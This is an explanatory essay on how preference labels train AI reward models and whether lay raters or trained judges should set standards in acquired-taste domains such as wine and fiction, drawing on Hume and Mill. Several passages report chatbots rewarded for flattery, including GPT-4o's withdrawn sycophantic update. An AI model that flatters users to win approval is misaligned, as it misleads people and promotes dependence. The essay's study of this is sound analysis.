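# Lay preference feedback and expert judgment in acquired-taste domains

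## Preference labels and acquired tastes

Companies train many AI models on preference labels, which record which of two or more outputs a person chose as better. Many of the people who give these labels are lay raters, who have no special training in the field they are judging. Trained judges have formed their judgment through long practice, study or comparison. In poetry, fiction, wine and visual art, lay raters often disagree with trained judges, and the disagreement tends to run in one direction.

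In December 2015, Sena-Esteves, Mota and Malfeito-Ferreira gave 114 people in Lisbon pairs of glasses of the same dry, rather astringent red wine, one plain and one with added sugar (*Patterns of sweetness preference in red wine according to consumer characterisation*, 2018). The tasters knew nothing about either glass. At the largest dose, 32 grams per litre, 65% of the 85 novices preferred the sweetened wine, compared with 36% of the 29 experienced drinkers. At the smaller doses, the two groups did not differ significantly. "Experienced" was a modest standard that covered people who had drunk wine regularly for over ten years and some newer drinkers who called themselves knowledgeable. The researchers urge caution because this group had only 29 people.

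Winemakers seem to show the same pattern more strongly. Blackman, Saliba and Schmidtke ran a similar test in 2010 on Semillon, an Australian white. Sena-Esteves and colleagues report that its maximum preference threshold was 16 grams of glucose per litre for novices and 2 grams for winemakers. Wine Australia's *Winegrowing Futures (Theme 5)*, a project summary that covers the Semillon research, suggests that a sweeter wine might please both novice and experienced consumers but change how winemakers receive it.

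A model trained on the novices' choices would learn to favour the sugar, while one trained on the winemakers' choices would learn to leave most of it out. Developers therefore have to decide whose choices the model should learn from.

### From a choice to a trained model

With text, the process starts when a language model produces two outputs for the same prompt (the user's request), or when two models produce one each. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of his course on training language models, includes an example from February 2025 in which two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other rhymes irregularly and plays on the fish's three-second memory. The labeler has to decide which poem is better.

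A rater picks one of two responses. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers it. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie in their early work. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the strength of the preference is lost.

Developers collect many such labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. They need it because raters can compare only a tiny share of the outputs that a language model might produce. The reward model has to extend their judgments to poems that nobody has rated. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

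P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two outputs, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives poem A a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 3 between them it is 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A reward score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out.

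During training, each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the reward model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the total penalty. If 65 of every 100 labels favour A, the total is smallest when the gap is about 0.62, because the formula then gives A a probability of 65%.

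The last step is preference tuning, in which developers train the original language model to produce outputs that score well and penalize it for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the labels directly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result of this step. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly tuning favors high scores.

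A large β can make a model write almost exclusively what only a moderate majority of raters prefer. If a model wrote poems A and B equally often before tuning, and A's score is 0.62 higher than B's, then with β at 1 the tuned model writes A 1.86 times as often as B, which matches the 65–35 split among the raters. With β at 5, it writes A about 22 times as often.

### What the formula assumes about raters

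The formula has one score for each output and no term for who is judging. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the method therefore treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The wine tasters do not fit that description, because the novices' choices imply a score gap of +0.62 in favour of the sweet glass and the experienced drinkers' choices imply a gap of −0.58. No single pair of scores can reproduce both gaps, so a reward model trained on a mixed group learns a compromise that depends on how many of each kind of taster the developers recruited.

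A 65–35 split can arise because every rater is somewhat unsure, or because 65% of raters firmly prefer one output and 35% firmly prefer the other. One label from each rater on a single pair of outputs cannot distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, cites a more general result that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and developers would need rankings of three or more outputs. The survey also notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of single scores can represent.

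The formula is still useful because it is simple and works well enough where raters mostly agree. Problems arise when the disagreement has a structure that the formula cannot represent, and acquired tastes are a likely source of such structure.

### What makes a taste acquired

An acquired taste is a liking that most people lack at first and that some gain through exposure, practice or instruction. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, draw on Kevin Melchionne's essay "Acquired Taste" (2007) for a similar definition, stressing that the liking develops with repeated exposure and that people often have to overcome an initial aversion or indifference. The idea applies well beyond food. Mimesis Journals' *Acquired Taste* (2018), an entry in a lexicon of aesthetics, gives the example of children, who seldom take to jazz or classical music unprompted but can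 learn to appreciate them as adults.

That entry separates a weak sense of "acquired taste" from a strong one. In the weak sense, a person learns enough to appreciate qualities that were already there. In the strong sense, a person changes their own preferences, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by conforming to the people around them. The two can look the same to an observer, since someone who praises a difficult poem may have learned to appreciate it or may have learned that clever people praise it. Melchionne also allows that people can deceive themselves into believing they like something when they do not.

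Chapman and Gneezy offer a test for part of this problem. Someone who likes the taste of coffee should be happy to drink good decaf alone, while someone who drinks it for the caffeine or for social approval should not. No one has an equally clear test for poetry, but blind comparisons, in which raters do not know who wrote each poem, are nearly as good. They prevent raters from favoring a poem because its author is famous, but not from following a school's rules out of habit.

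Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more after repeated encounters, an effect they call mere exposure. Chapman and Gneezy list it as one way an acquired taste can form, along with habituation (the bitterness of coffee stops bothering the drinker) and conditioning (the drinker links the bitterness with the lift that follows). But mere exposure requires no attention, comparison or study, and it can work on an advertising jingle as well as on a string quartet. If trained judges liked demanding work only because they had encountered more of it, their preference would be weak evidence of its quality. Practice can also build skill. In *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, Arielli (2016) describes a reader who has learned to follow the intricacies of nineteenth-century Russian novels. Each new one takes less effort, so the reader can enjoy books that used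 to be too much work.

Specialist knowledge of fact is different again, because it can be checked. If a chatbot states the dose of a drug, a pharmacist can look it up, and a rater who prefers the wrong dose is mistaken however many others agree. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured an error of this kind. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in tones that ranged from hesitant to assertive, and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. They then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves. The crowdworkers had marked too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger when the text was more assertive.

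Nobody can look up the right amount of sugar for a wine the way they can look up the correct dose of a drug. A gap between lay raters and trained judges is therefore harder to interpret in matters of taste than in medicine, because it does not by itself show that anyone is wrong. Some disagreements about taste do involve facts, though. A laboratory can detect a spoiled wine, and a reader can miss that a narrator is lying.

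### Random error and systematic divergence

Raters get tired, click the wrong button and change their minds. These errors fall in both directions and tend to cancel as labels accumulate. Suppose 65% of all novices would choose the sweet glass. A sample of 100 independent novices will typically miss that figure by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

The larger sample makes the novices' figure more exact but will not move it towards the experienced drinkers' 36%. A gap like this, which keeps its direction when researchers collect more labels, is a systematic divergence. The term does not imply that either group is right. A developer who dislikes the result cannot fix it by buying more labels from the same sort of people, and has to change who gives the labels, the instructions, or how the labels count.

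With 29 tasters, the experienced drinkers' figure could easily be off by 9 points in either direction, so the size of the Lisbon gap is uncertain. Its direction is more certain, because the Semillon experiment found a gap in the same direction with a different wine in a different country.

### Measuring agreement and preference

To find out whether raters share a standard, researchers measure how often they agree. Raw agreement misleads, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

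kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. If two raters pick the same poem in 75% of pairs, and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. If two raters each pick the sweeter wine 90% of the time, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of pairs, so an observed agreement of 85%, though higher than 75%, gives a kappa of only 0.17.

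Annotators can agree with one another and still share the same bias. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, a measure related to kappa, and found good agreement among crowdworkers, with scores of 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. Yet crowdworkers recruited in much the same way marked too few factual errors. In matters of taste, high kappa within each group and low kappa between the groups suggest that the groups have different standards. Low kappa everywhere suggests noise or purely personal tastes.

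Many studies report odds to show which output people prefer, which kappa does not show. Among the novices in Lisbon, the odds of choosing the sweet glass were 65 to 35, or 1.86. Among the experienced drinkers they were 36 to 64, or 0.56. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is 3.3, although the novices were only 1.8 times as likely as the experienced drinkers to choose the sweet glass. Studies of writing often use the ratio to compare two kinds of work instead of two groups of people. For example, they divide the odds that readers choose a model's text by the odds that they choose a human author's. A value of 1 then means no preference, and a value below 1 means that readers favour the human author.

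### Prompting and fine-tuning

Developers and users can change what a model writes by prompting or fine-tuning it. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the model's input. Hosking and colleagues produced their assertive texts this way, with a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the instruction is removed. Fine-tuning trains the model further, changing its weights so that the new behaviour persists without any instruction. Preference tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, and another trains the model to imitate chosen texts, such as the works of a single novelist.

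If trained judges dislike fiction that a model writes from a prompt, the cause may be the prompt, the preference labels used to tune the model earlier, or something the model cannot do at all. Their dislike alone therefore doesn't establish what the model can write. Fine-tuning the same model on other texts or other raters' labels helps to tell these causes apart.

There are four competing views about whose choices a model should learn. The first is that it should learn from ordinary users, because it is there to serve them. The second, which goes back to David Hume and John Stuart Mill, is that it should learn from trained judges. The third, from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, is that trained taste is largely a mark of social class, and the fourth is that there should be no single standard. Defenders of these views disagree about whether lay raters have different tastes or misread the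 work, whether training sharpens perception or teaches conformity, what happens to a minority's judgment when developers pool everyone's labels, and whether one model can satisfy both lay and expert readers.

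## The case for ordinary users as judges

The argument for ordinary users is that people buy wine to drink it and open a chatbot because they want something from it, so makers should ask them whether the product is good. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, warn that developers who optimise only for technical tests may build impressive models that fail to meet people's needs. All three work at Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies.

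A related claim is that nobody can be mistaken about their own enjoyment. A novice can agree with an expert that a wine is unbalanced or that a poem's rhymes are stale, and still like the wine or the poem. The claim covers only enjoyment, not matters of fact such as the dose of a drug.

Defenders also argue that a broad panel is harder for people with a stake in the result to influence in their favor. Someone has to appoint a small panel, and producers soon learn its members' names and habits. A producer can sway a panel of three critics by winning over two of them, but cannot court 20,000 strangers one at a time.

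A large panel can still be unreliable. Petrova and her co-authors criticise Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, because its raters are self-selected and because some developers tested models there privately without disclosing it. They prefer to pay a sample balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. The make-up of the sample can change a model's ranking considerably. Among 28 models, Mistral's Magistral Medium came second with British raters aged 18 to 34 and tenth with those aged 55 and over. But even a balanced sample doesn't prevent developers from exploiting a bias that most people share.

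### Blind tastings of cheap and expensive wine

The best-known evidence for trusting ordinary drinkers comes from 17 blind tastings that the critic Robin Goldstein ran in the United States between April 2007 and February 2008. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyses the 6,175 ratings that 506 unpaid volunteers gave to 523 wines, priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. Before any discussion, each taster rated the wine overall as bad, okay, good or great, which the researchers coded as 1 to 4.

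They then fitted a line to the ratings:

rating = a + b × ln(price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a step from $5 to $10 counts the same as one from $50 to $100. If people enjoyed expensive wine more, b would be positive. Across all tasters it was −0.038, small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

About 12% of the participants had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, so the researchers also fitted a separate line for them. The two groups' slopes had opposite signs, and still did when the researchers adjusted for how generously each taster rated wines and when they dropped the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines.

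| Value of b | Untrained tasters | Trained tasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All wines | −0.048 | +0.090 |
| All wines, allowing for each taster's generosity | −0.064 | +0.087 |
| Wines from $6 to $15 | −0.182 | +0.239 |

The first row implies that if one wine costs ten times as much as another, untrained tasters would rate it about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters about 7 points higher. The difference between the two slopes is fairly secure (p = 0.015). The upward slope for trained tasters is less certain (p = 0.095), and it is based on roughly 60 people, some of whom may have taken no more than one course.

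These averages are very poor at predicting a single rating, since price and training together account for only about half of one per cent of the variation. A shopper can conclude that paying more buys no extra pleasure on average, but not that cheap wine tastes better.

Goldstein and colleagues advise non-experts not to expect more enjoyment from a wine "simply because it is expensive or is appreciated by experts". In an earlier working paper, Goldstein and colleagues went further, suggesting that prices and expert recommendations may both be poor guides for non-experts. The data directly support the advice about price but give less support to the advice about experts, because nobody compared the volunteers' ratings with critics' scores for the same bottles. The advice about experts rests instead on the trained minority of the volunteers, and the researchers leave open whether those people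 acquired their taste or took up wine because they already had it.

Ashton's later *Wine as an Experience Good* supports the same conclusion. Members of a wine club rated red Bordeaux and white Burgundy priced from $20 to $119 in four blind tastings. Their enjoyment was unrelated to price in three of the tastings and fell as price rose in the fourth. Wine-club members are presumably keener on wine than the average drinker, so the result probably isn't confined to people who rarely drink it.

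Goldstein and colleagues also cite experiments by R. L. Weil, which support the case less than they seem to. Weil poured three glasses, two of them from the same bottle, and asked tasters to find the odd one out. One wine came from a vintage that the critic Robert Parker had praised, the other from a vintage he had panned. Tasters were right 41% of the time, against 33% expected from guessing, and those who were right preferred the panned vintage about as often as the praised one. But if everyone who could not tell the wines apart guessed, only about 12% of the tasters could tell, and about 70% of the correct answers were lucky guesses. The even split is therefore weak evidence about what people prefer when they can taste the difference.

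### What price can stand for

Price is only a rough measure of expert judgment, so Goldstein's result bears on that judgment only indirectly. Oczkowski and Doucouliagos (2015), in *Wine prices and quality ratings*, pooled more than 180 statistical models of wine prices and found a partial correlation of +0.30 between price and quality rating, which means ratings account for about 9% of the price variation left after other factors. Núñez, Martín‐Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *How much are we willing to pay for quality wine?*, corrected a larger set of studies for publication bias and put the effect of ratings on price at around 5–6%. If that means 5.5% per rating point, a wine rated 20 points higher would cost nearly three times as much, whereas the most expensive bottle in Goldstein's tastings cost 91 times as much as the cheapest.

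Reputation accounts for part of the rest. Experts also help set prices. Parker's scores, for example, raised the price of Bordeaux, so price is partly a result of expert opinion as well as an imperfect sign of it.

Lay ratings can still reflect properties of the wine itself. In *Price Information Influences the Subjective Experience of Wine*, a field experiment with 140 tasters, people rated the more expensive wines as more intense even when they had no price information. An untrained drinker may, however, notice that intensity without liking it.

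Charles Sturt University's *Wine prices*, a news release about Oczkowski and Doucouliagos's work, reports that people who consult expert reviews are more likely to choose better wine than people who go by price alone. This is nearly the opposite of Goldstein's advice to shoppers, but the two are compatible because "better" in the release means better in the experts' opinion. The reviews should therefore help shoppers who share the experts' taste, but the release offers no evidence that they will help anyone else.

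### What a broad public rewards in chatbots

Prolific's HUMAINE project collects ordinary people's votes on chatbots. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers the project through June 2026, draws on 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by 23,707 people in the UK and US. Each participant picks a topic and sends every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chooses a winner or declares a tie.

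Prolific tested whether these votes reward effective answers or just long and flattering ones. It counted a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when a less effective answer won but was longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1. Longer answers also did slightly worse than shorter ones, which is evidence against the concern that the public will vote for padding.

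However, no trained judge helped measure this "taste". Language models scored the answers for effectiveness and flattery, and Prolific calls the surface scores proxies. The ratio therefore reflects how often the public preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more effective. Many of the conversations were about subjects like code, health or law, where effectiveness has little to do with acquired taste. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells access to raters like these. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes its "diverse, representative pool of verified participants".

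The ratio also leaves out most of the votes. Prolific reports that the gap between taste wins and cheap wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, while the share of contests decided on surface appeal rose from 6.6% towards 9%. If those contests are the cheap wins, the two kinds of win together make up only about a quarter of all votes, and the ratio of taste wins to cheap wins had fallen to roughly 1.7 to 1 by 2026. Prolific attributes the change to models becoming more alike in substance, so that surface appeal decides more of the close contests.

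The public did reward flattery. When one answer was more flattering by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.33. Some of that came from differences between models, and after Prolific adjusted for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12. The adjusted odds ratio for effectiveness was higher, at 1.28.

Prolific attributes the drop from 1.33 to 1.12 to weak models that happen to flatter. This explanation is puzzling because weak models lose more often, which should lower the unadjusted figure. The drop would make sense if stronger models flattered more, but Prolific also reports that the models that rely on flattery rank near the bottom. Whatever the explanation, 1.12 is the better estimate of the effect of flattery alone.

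An odds ratio of 1.12 means that, between two otherwise equal answers, the more flattering one wins about 53% of the time. Preference tuning can amplify that slight edge. In the earlier example of the two poems, tuning raised the raters' odds to the fifth power. With tuning of that strength, a model that had been equally likely to give either answer would give the more flattering one 1.8 times as often as the other, or 4.2 times as often if the reward model had learned the unadjusted odds ratio of 1.33. The same tuning would also favour a more effective answer by a factor of 3.4, so training on the public's votes would make the model's answers both more effective and more flattering. For this reason, Prolific warns developers not to train on the pooled votes.

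Balanced sampling cannot correct for users' liking for flattery, which can do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions. Someone who thinks products should serve their users can therefore object to flattery without appealing to expert taste.

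### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

Fiction is closer to an acquired taste than most chatbot conversations are, and researchers already use the public's votes to train models to judge it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its data from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported that r/WritingPrompts had 18.9 million members.

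The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. They kept only stories with at least 10 votes and pairs with a clear gap in votes. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it could not have won just by having more time to collect votes. Winners tended to be longer than losers, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

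The best reward models trained on these pairs picked the story with more votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model tested without such training, scored 73%, and small untrained models 56–60%. Popular taste in stories is evidently regular enough to learn. Asking a trained judge to reason step by step before deciding lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The trained judge did much worse on new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed 46 crowdworkers the stories the judge ranked highest and lowest. The crowdworkers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The researchers treat this as confirmation, but it is a small margin between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked of 64 stories.

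On five outside sets of writing comparisons, most of them labelled by experts, the judge scored between 47% and 54% on four, which is about chance, and 67% on the fifth. Differences between Reddit users' taste and experts' can't explain all four low scores, because one of those sets, from LM Arena, consists of votes by the public, and the judge scored only 54% on it. The outside sets also contain mostly edited machine text, whereas LitBench has whole stories by people, and this difference probably explains some of the failure.

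Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what wins. The favoured stories often had a twist, a joke or clever wordplay. In one, a singer performing in triumph to a roaring crowd turns out to be in the shower. Losing stories often felt dry, or had confusing plots, strange diction or too many characters for their length. These can be real faults, but a first-time reader might make the same complaints about a good but demanding story, and vote counts can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers acknowledge that votes also depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation, and suggest expert critiques as a better source for future work.

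Other researchers are building on the Reddit votes anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, included LitBench's training pairs in the data for a general-purpose reward model. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether altered models wrote more creative stories by using a judge of this kind, instructed to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit.

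### First liking and later liking

The most serious objection to all this evidence is that, even if users should decide, it records their judgments too early. A taster who has had one sip, or a reader who has read a story once, reports a first reaction, but people use products for much longer than that.

Food researchers have good evidence that people's first preferences can differ from their preferences after repeated exposure. In *How we learn to like*, Hong (2025) reviews experiments in which people first preferred saltier white bread or stronger iced tea and later moved towards milder versions. In a study of soft drinks, the sweetest one lost the most appeal. In *Impact of the arousal potential of uncommon drinks on the repeated exposure effect*, 89 people tried four unfamiliar fruit drinks over 24 sessions. They came to like the novel, complex ones more, while their liking for the sweeter,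 less challenging ones did not change. In *Familiarity, monotony, or variety*, Köster and Mojet (2016) argue that people enjoy simple flavours at first but soon find them boring. If the same is true of stories, readers might vote for a twist ending at first but be tired of twists by the tenth story.

Repeated tasting does not always make people like a drink more. In *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* (2014), Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues had 45 students taste drinks over six days and grouped 316 person-drink pairs by how the ratings changed. In 41% of the pairs, strong likes and dislikes held steady. In another 47%, liking fell by about a tenth of a point a day on a seven-point scale. Only 11% showed a clear rise, and those drinks had started out disliked. In *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness* (2007), 28 tea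 drinkers came to like the less sweet teas more over 20 sessions and grew tired of the sweeter ones, but they did not choose the less sweet teas more often.

OpenAI had a version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback, which includes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

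Defenders of ordinary users argue against leaving the decision to experts because most users never take the training. Only 12% of Goldstein's volunteers had any, even though the volunteers probably included more than their share of people from the food and wine trades. A bottle chosen for the palate a drinker would have after a sommelier course is wasted on a drinker who never takes one. In the Lisbon tasting, 65% of the novices but only 36% of the experienced drinkers chose the sweetened wine. If experience alone explains that difference, more than half of the novices would still have to become experienced before the sweetened wine lost its majority in that group.

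This is a good reply to the experts, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the people in the bread, tea and soft-drink experiments took no course. Their liking changed through ordinary repetition, which daily chatbot users also get. A consistent defender of ordinary users would ask them again after weeks of use. HUMAINE's participants vote at the end of one conversation, typically six exchanges long, and a Reddit vote does not show whether the reader ever wanted to read the story again.

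## The case for trained judges

David Hume also distrusted first reactions in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He wrote that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies a first reading, so readers miss how the parts fit together, and that some florid writing pleases at once but soon loses its appeal. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would correct some of these errors, but Hume thought most of them would still be poor judges because they lack skills that rereading does not teach.

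### Hume's true judges

Like the defenders of ordinary users, Hume held that a feeling of pleasure cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that, on his theory, even the worst critic says nothing false in ranking one work above another. Yet Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal, and he wanted to explain how some people's feelings could be a better guide than others'.

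Hume's main example comes from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

The key proves that the kinsmen could taste something the others missed, but not that the wine would have been better without it. Each man noticed only half of what was there, which is a reason to consult more than one judge. Both called the wine good, so a label that recorded only their verdicts would have left out what they alone had tasted.

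Hume calls this fine discrimination "delicacy". A true judge also needs practice in the art and experience comparing many works of the same kind. He must be free of prejudice, so he sets aside any friendship or quarrel with the author and adopts the viewpoint of the work's intended audience. He also needs the good sense to see how the parts serve the work's purpose. Few people have all five qualities, and Hume says the "joint verdict" of those who do is the standard of taste.

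Hume does not think this standard can settle every difference in taste. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume considers such differences blameless. But he thinks a critic who approves of only one kind of writing is mistaken.

A developer who followed Hume would test raters for his five qualities of a good judge before counting their labels. Those who passed would read each pair more than once, without seeing the authors' names, and the developer would train the model on the choices they largely agreed on. Where good judges split by age or temperament, the developer would record no winner.

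The winner can depend on who votes. In the Lisbon wine tasting, the sweetened wine wins with about 58% if all 114 tasters have one vote each, but loses with 36% if only the 29 experienced drinkers vote. However, a 64–36 split among the experienced drinkers is a weak joint verdict, and they had met only a loose standard of practice. Someone applying Hume's rule would have to look for better judges or conclude that the drinkers' disagreement is blameless.

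### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). The more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Mill does not count the preferences of people who "only know their own side of the question".

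Mill was comparing mental pleasures with bodily ones, and whole ways of life with each other. Someone who applies his test to two poems is using his method, but can't rely on his conclusion that the "higher" pleasure wins.

Mill's judges are not quite the same people as experts, because he requires them to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. A sommelier who finds every sweet wine sickly fails that requirement as surely as a novice who finds every dry wine sour. Suppose 100 raters choose between a neatly rhymed poem and a difficult one:

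| Raters | Choose the rhymed poem | Choose the difficult poem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 who have read only simple verse | 48 | 12 |
| 30 who enjoy both kinds | 12 | 18 |
| 10 who enjoy only difficult verse | 0 | 10 |

If every rater gets one vote, the rhymed poem wins 60–40. If the developer counts only raters with practice in difficult verse, it loses 28–12. Under Mill's rule only the middle group votes, and the rhymed poem loses 18–12. Hume, too, might exclude the last ten raters, since they approve of only one kind of writing.

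Mill also separates what people choose from what they value. He says people often take the nearer pleasure while knowing it is worth less. A tired rater might pick the light story for tonight and still think the other one is better. A developer who followed Mill would therefore ask raters which story they value more, not just which one they want to read now.

### Good judges and good works

A developer could look for Hume's judges among critics who admire good books, but this search is circular if good books are simply the ones that good critics admire. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, traces this charge of circularity back to 1938 and defends Hume against it.

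Most of the five qualities can be checked without deciding which books are good. People can tell whether a critic reasons well or has a grudge against an author. Practice and comparison, on Windsor's reading, require only that the critic has encountered enough works of enough kinds, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder to establish. A critic has to notice a detail in a poem and also respond to it in the right way, and the response is difficult to test without already knowing what makes poems good.

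Windsor finds Hume's solution in what scholars call the test of time. Homer has pleased readers in many countries for over two thousand years. People can draw rough rules from works like his about what pleases, then use those rules to test a critic on less obvious cases. Windsor imagines two visitors looking at Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* in London. Both might think it a great painting, but only one notices that a disciple's far hand is too large. If this happens with picture after picture, that visitor probably has the more delicate taste. The evidence is never conclusive, because an oversized hand might be no fault in a cubist painting.

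The same method could qualify judges of AI writing. A developer can't wait two centuries to see whether a chatbot's poem lasts, but it can first test the judges on older work. It could take little-known poems by long-admired poets, spoil a line in each, and ask candidates which version is the original. Success would not depend on what any critic thinks of the chatbot, though it might depend partly on knowing the style of the period.

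Critics can influence which works pass the test of time. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the critic Roberto Longhi with his revival. Windsor replies that a work passes the test if admiration becomes lasting and general, whoever started it. This avoids the logical circle but leaves the test weaker as evidence, because critics also influence what schools teach and museums display, which affects what the public comes to admire. Bourdieu's followers would add that critics and schools serve a particular social class.

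Even if developers can identify people with the five qualities, they still need a reason to treat those people as authorities. The philosopher Peter Kivy argued that Hume had only replaced a value judgment about art with one about critics, since saying that someone has "good sense" already expresses approval. Hume's answer is that everyone values these qualities in a critic. Windsor doubts that this holds for every art. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging paintings without studying them first. Windsor suggests that different kinds of work could have different standards and different qualified judges. A developer could accommodate this fairly easily by hiring separate panels for horror stories and sonnets.

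According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars also differ on whether Hume's judges are ideal critics who never disagree or actual critics with unavoidable biases. A developer can hire only actual critics, and will have to deal with their disagreements.

### Defending what took years to learn

Mill's judges may have a conflict of interest. Someone who spent years learning to like difficult poetry has a motive to believe it is better, because otherwise much of the effort was wasted. Hiding the poets' names doesn't remove this motive, since a trained reader can still recognise the kind of poem she learned to like. A professional critic may also have a reputation to protect.

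The panel also leaves out people who give up. Suppose 100 people take a course on modernist poetry, 40 come to love it, and 60 go back to what they read before. The judges will probably come from the 40, who will tend to agree that the course was worth it. But the other 60 have also read both kinds of poetry.

Mill could answer that most of the 60 never learned to enjoy the modernist poems and so know only one side of the comparison. That is probably true of many of them. But counting only the votes of people who enjoy difficult poetry makes a verdict in its favor more likely. It doesn't guarantee that verdict, because someone who enjoys both kinds can still prefer the simpler one.

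Mill has more trouble with people who once loved demanding work and later drifted away from it. He believed they had lost the capacity for it, which he compared to "a very tender plant" that dies without nourishment. This seems right for someone who works long hours and hasn't opened a novel in years, but it is too convenient as a general rule, because then nobody's change of mind could count against the harder pleasure. Developers would need to check separately whether someone has lost the capacity. If a former poetry critic can still pick out the spoiled line in a poem and still enjoys the original, but prefers thrillers, her label should count.

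In the Lisbon tasting, over a third of the experienced drinkers chose the sweetened wine, which is a little evidence against the idea that experienced people always favor the taste that is harder to acquire. But the winemakers in the Semillon study preferred much less sugar than novices did, and blind preferences can't show how much of that difference came from sharper perception and how much from habit or investment.

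### Why someone else should care

Even if the judges are competent and honest, a reader who likes the rhymed goldfish poem can ask why their opinion should matter to her. Jerrold Levinson raised this question in "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002).

Levinson's answer appeals to the reader's own interest. Masterpieces that have lasted have proved able to give people unusually rewarding experiences, and true judges are the people who can appreciate them most fully. Their preferences among other works are therefore a good guide to what would reward the rest of us if we learned to appreciate it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay that builds on Levinson, contrasts this with the answer of the philosopher Jeffrey Wieand, who thinks the standard mainly lets people find out whether their taste is good or bad. Levinson's answer is better for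 someone deciding what to read, because Wieand's gives her no reason to expect more pleasure.

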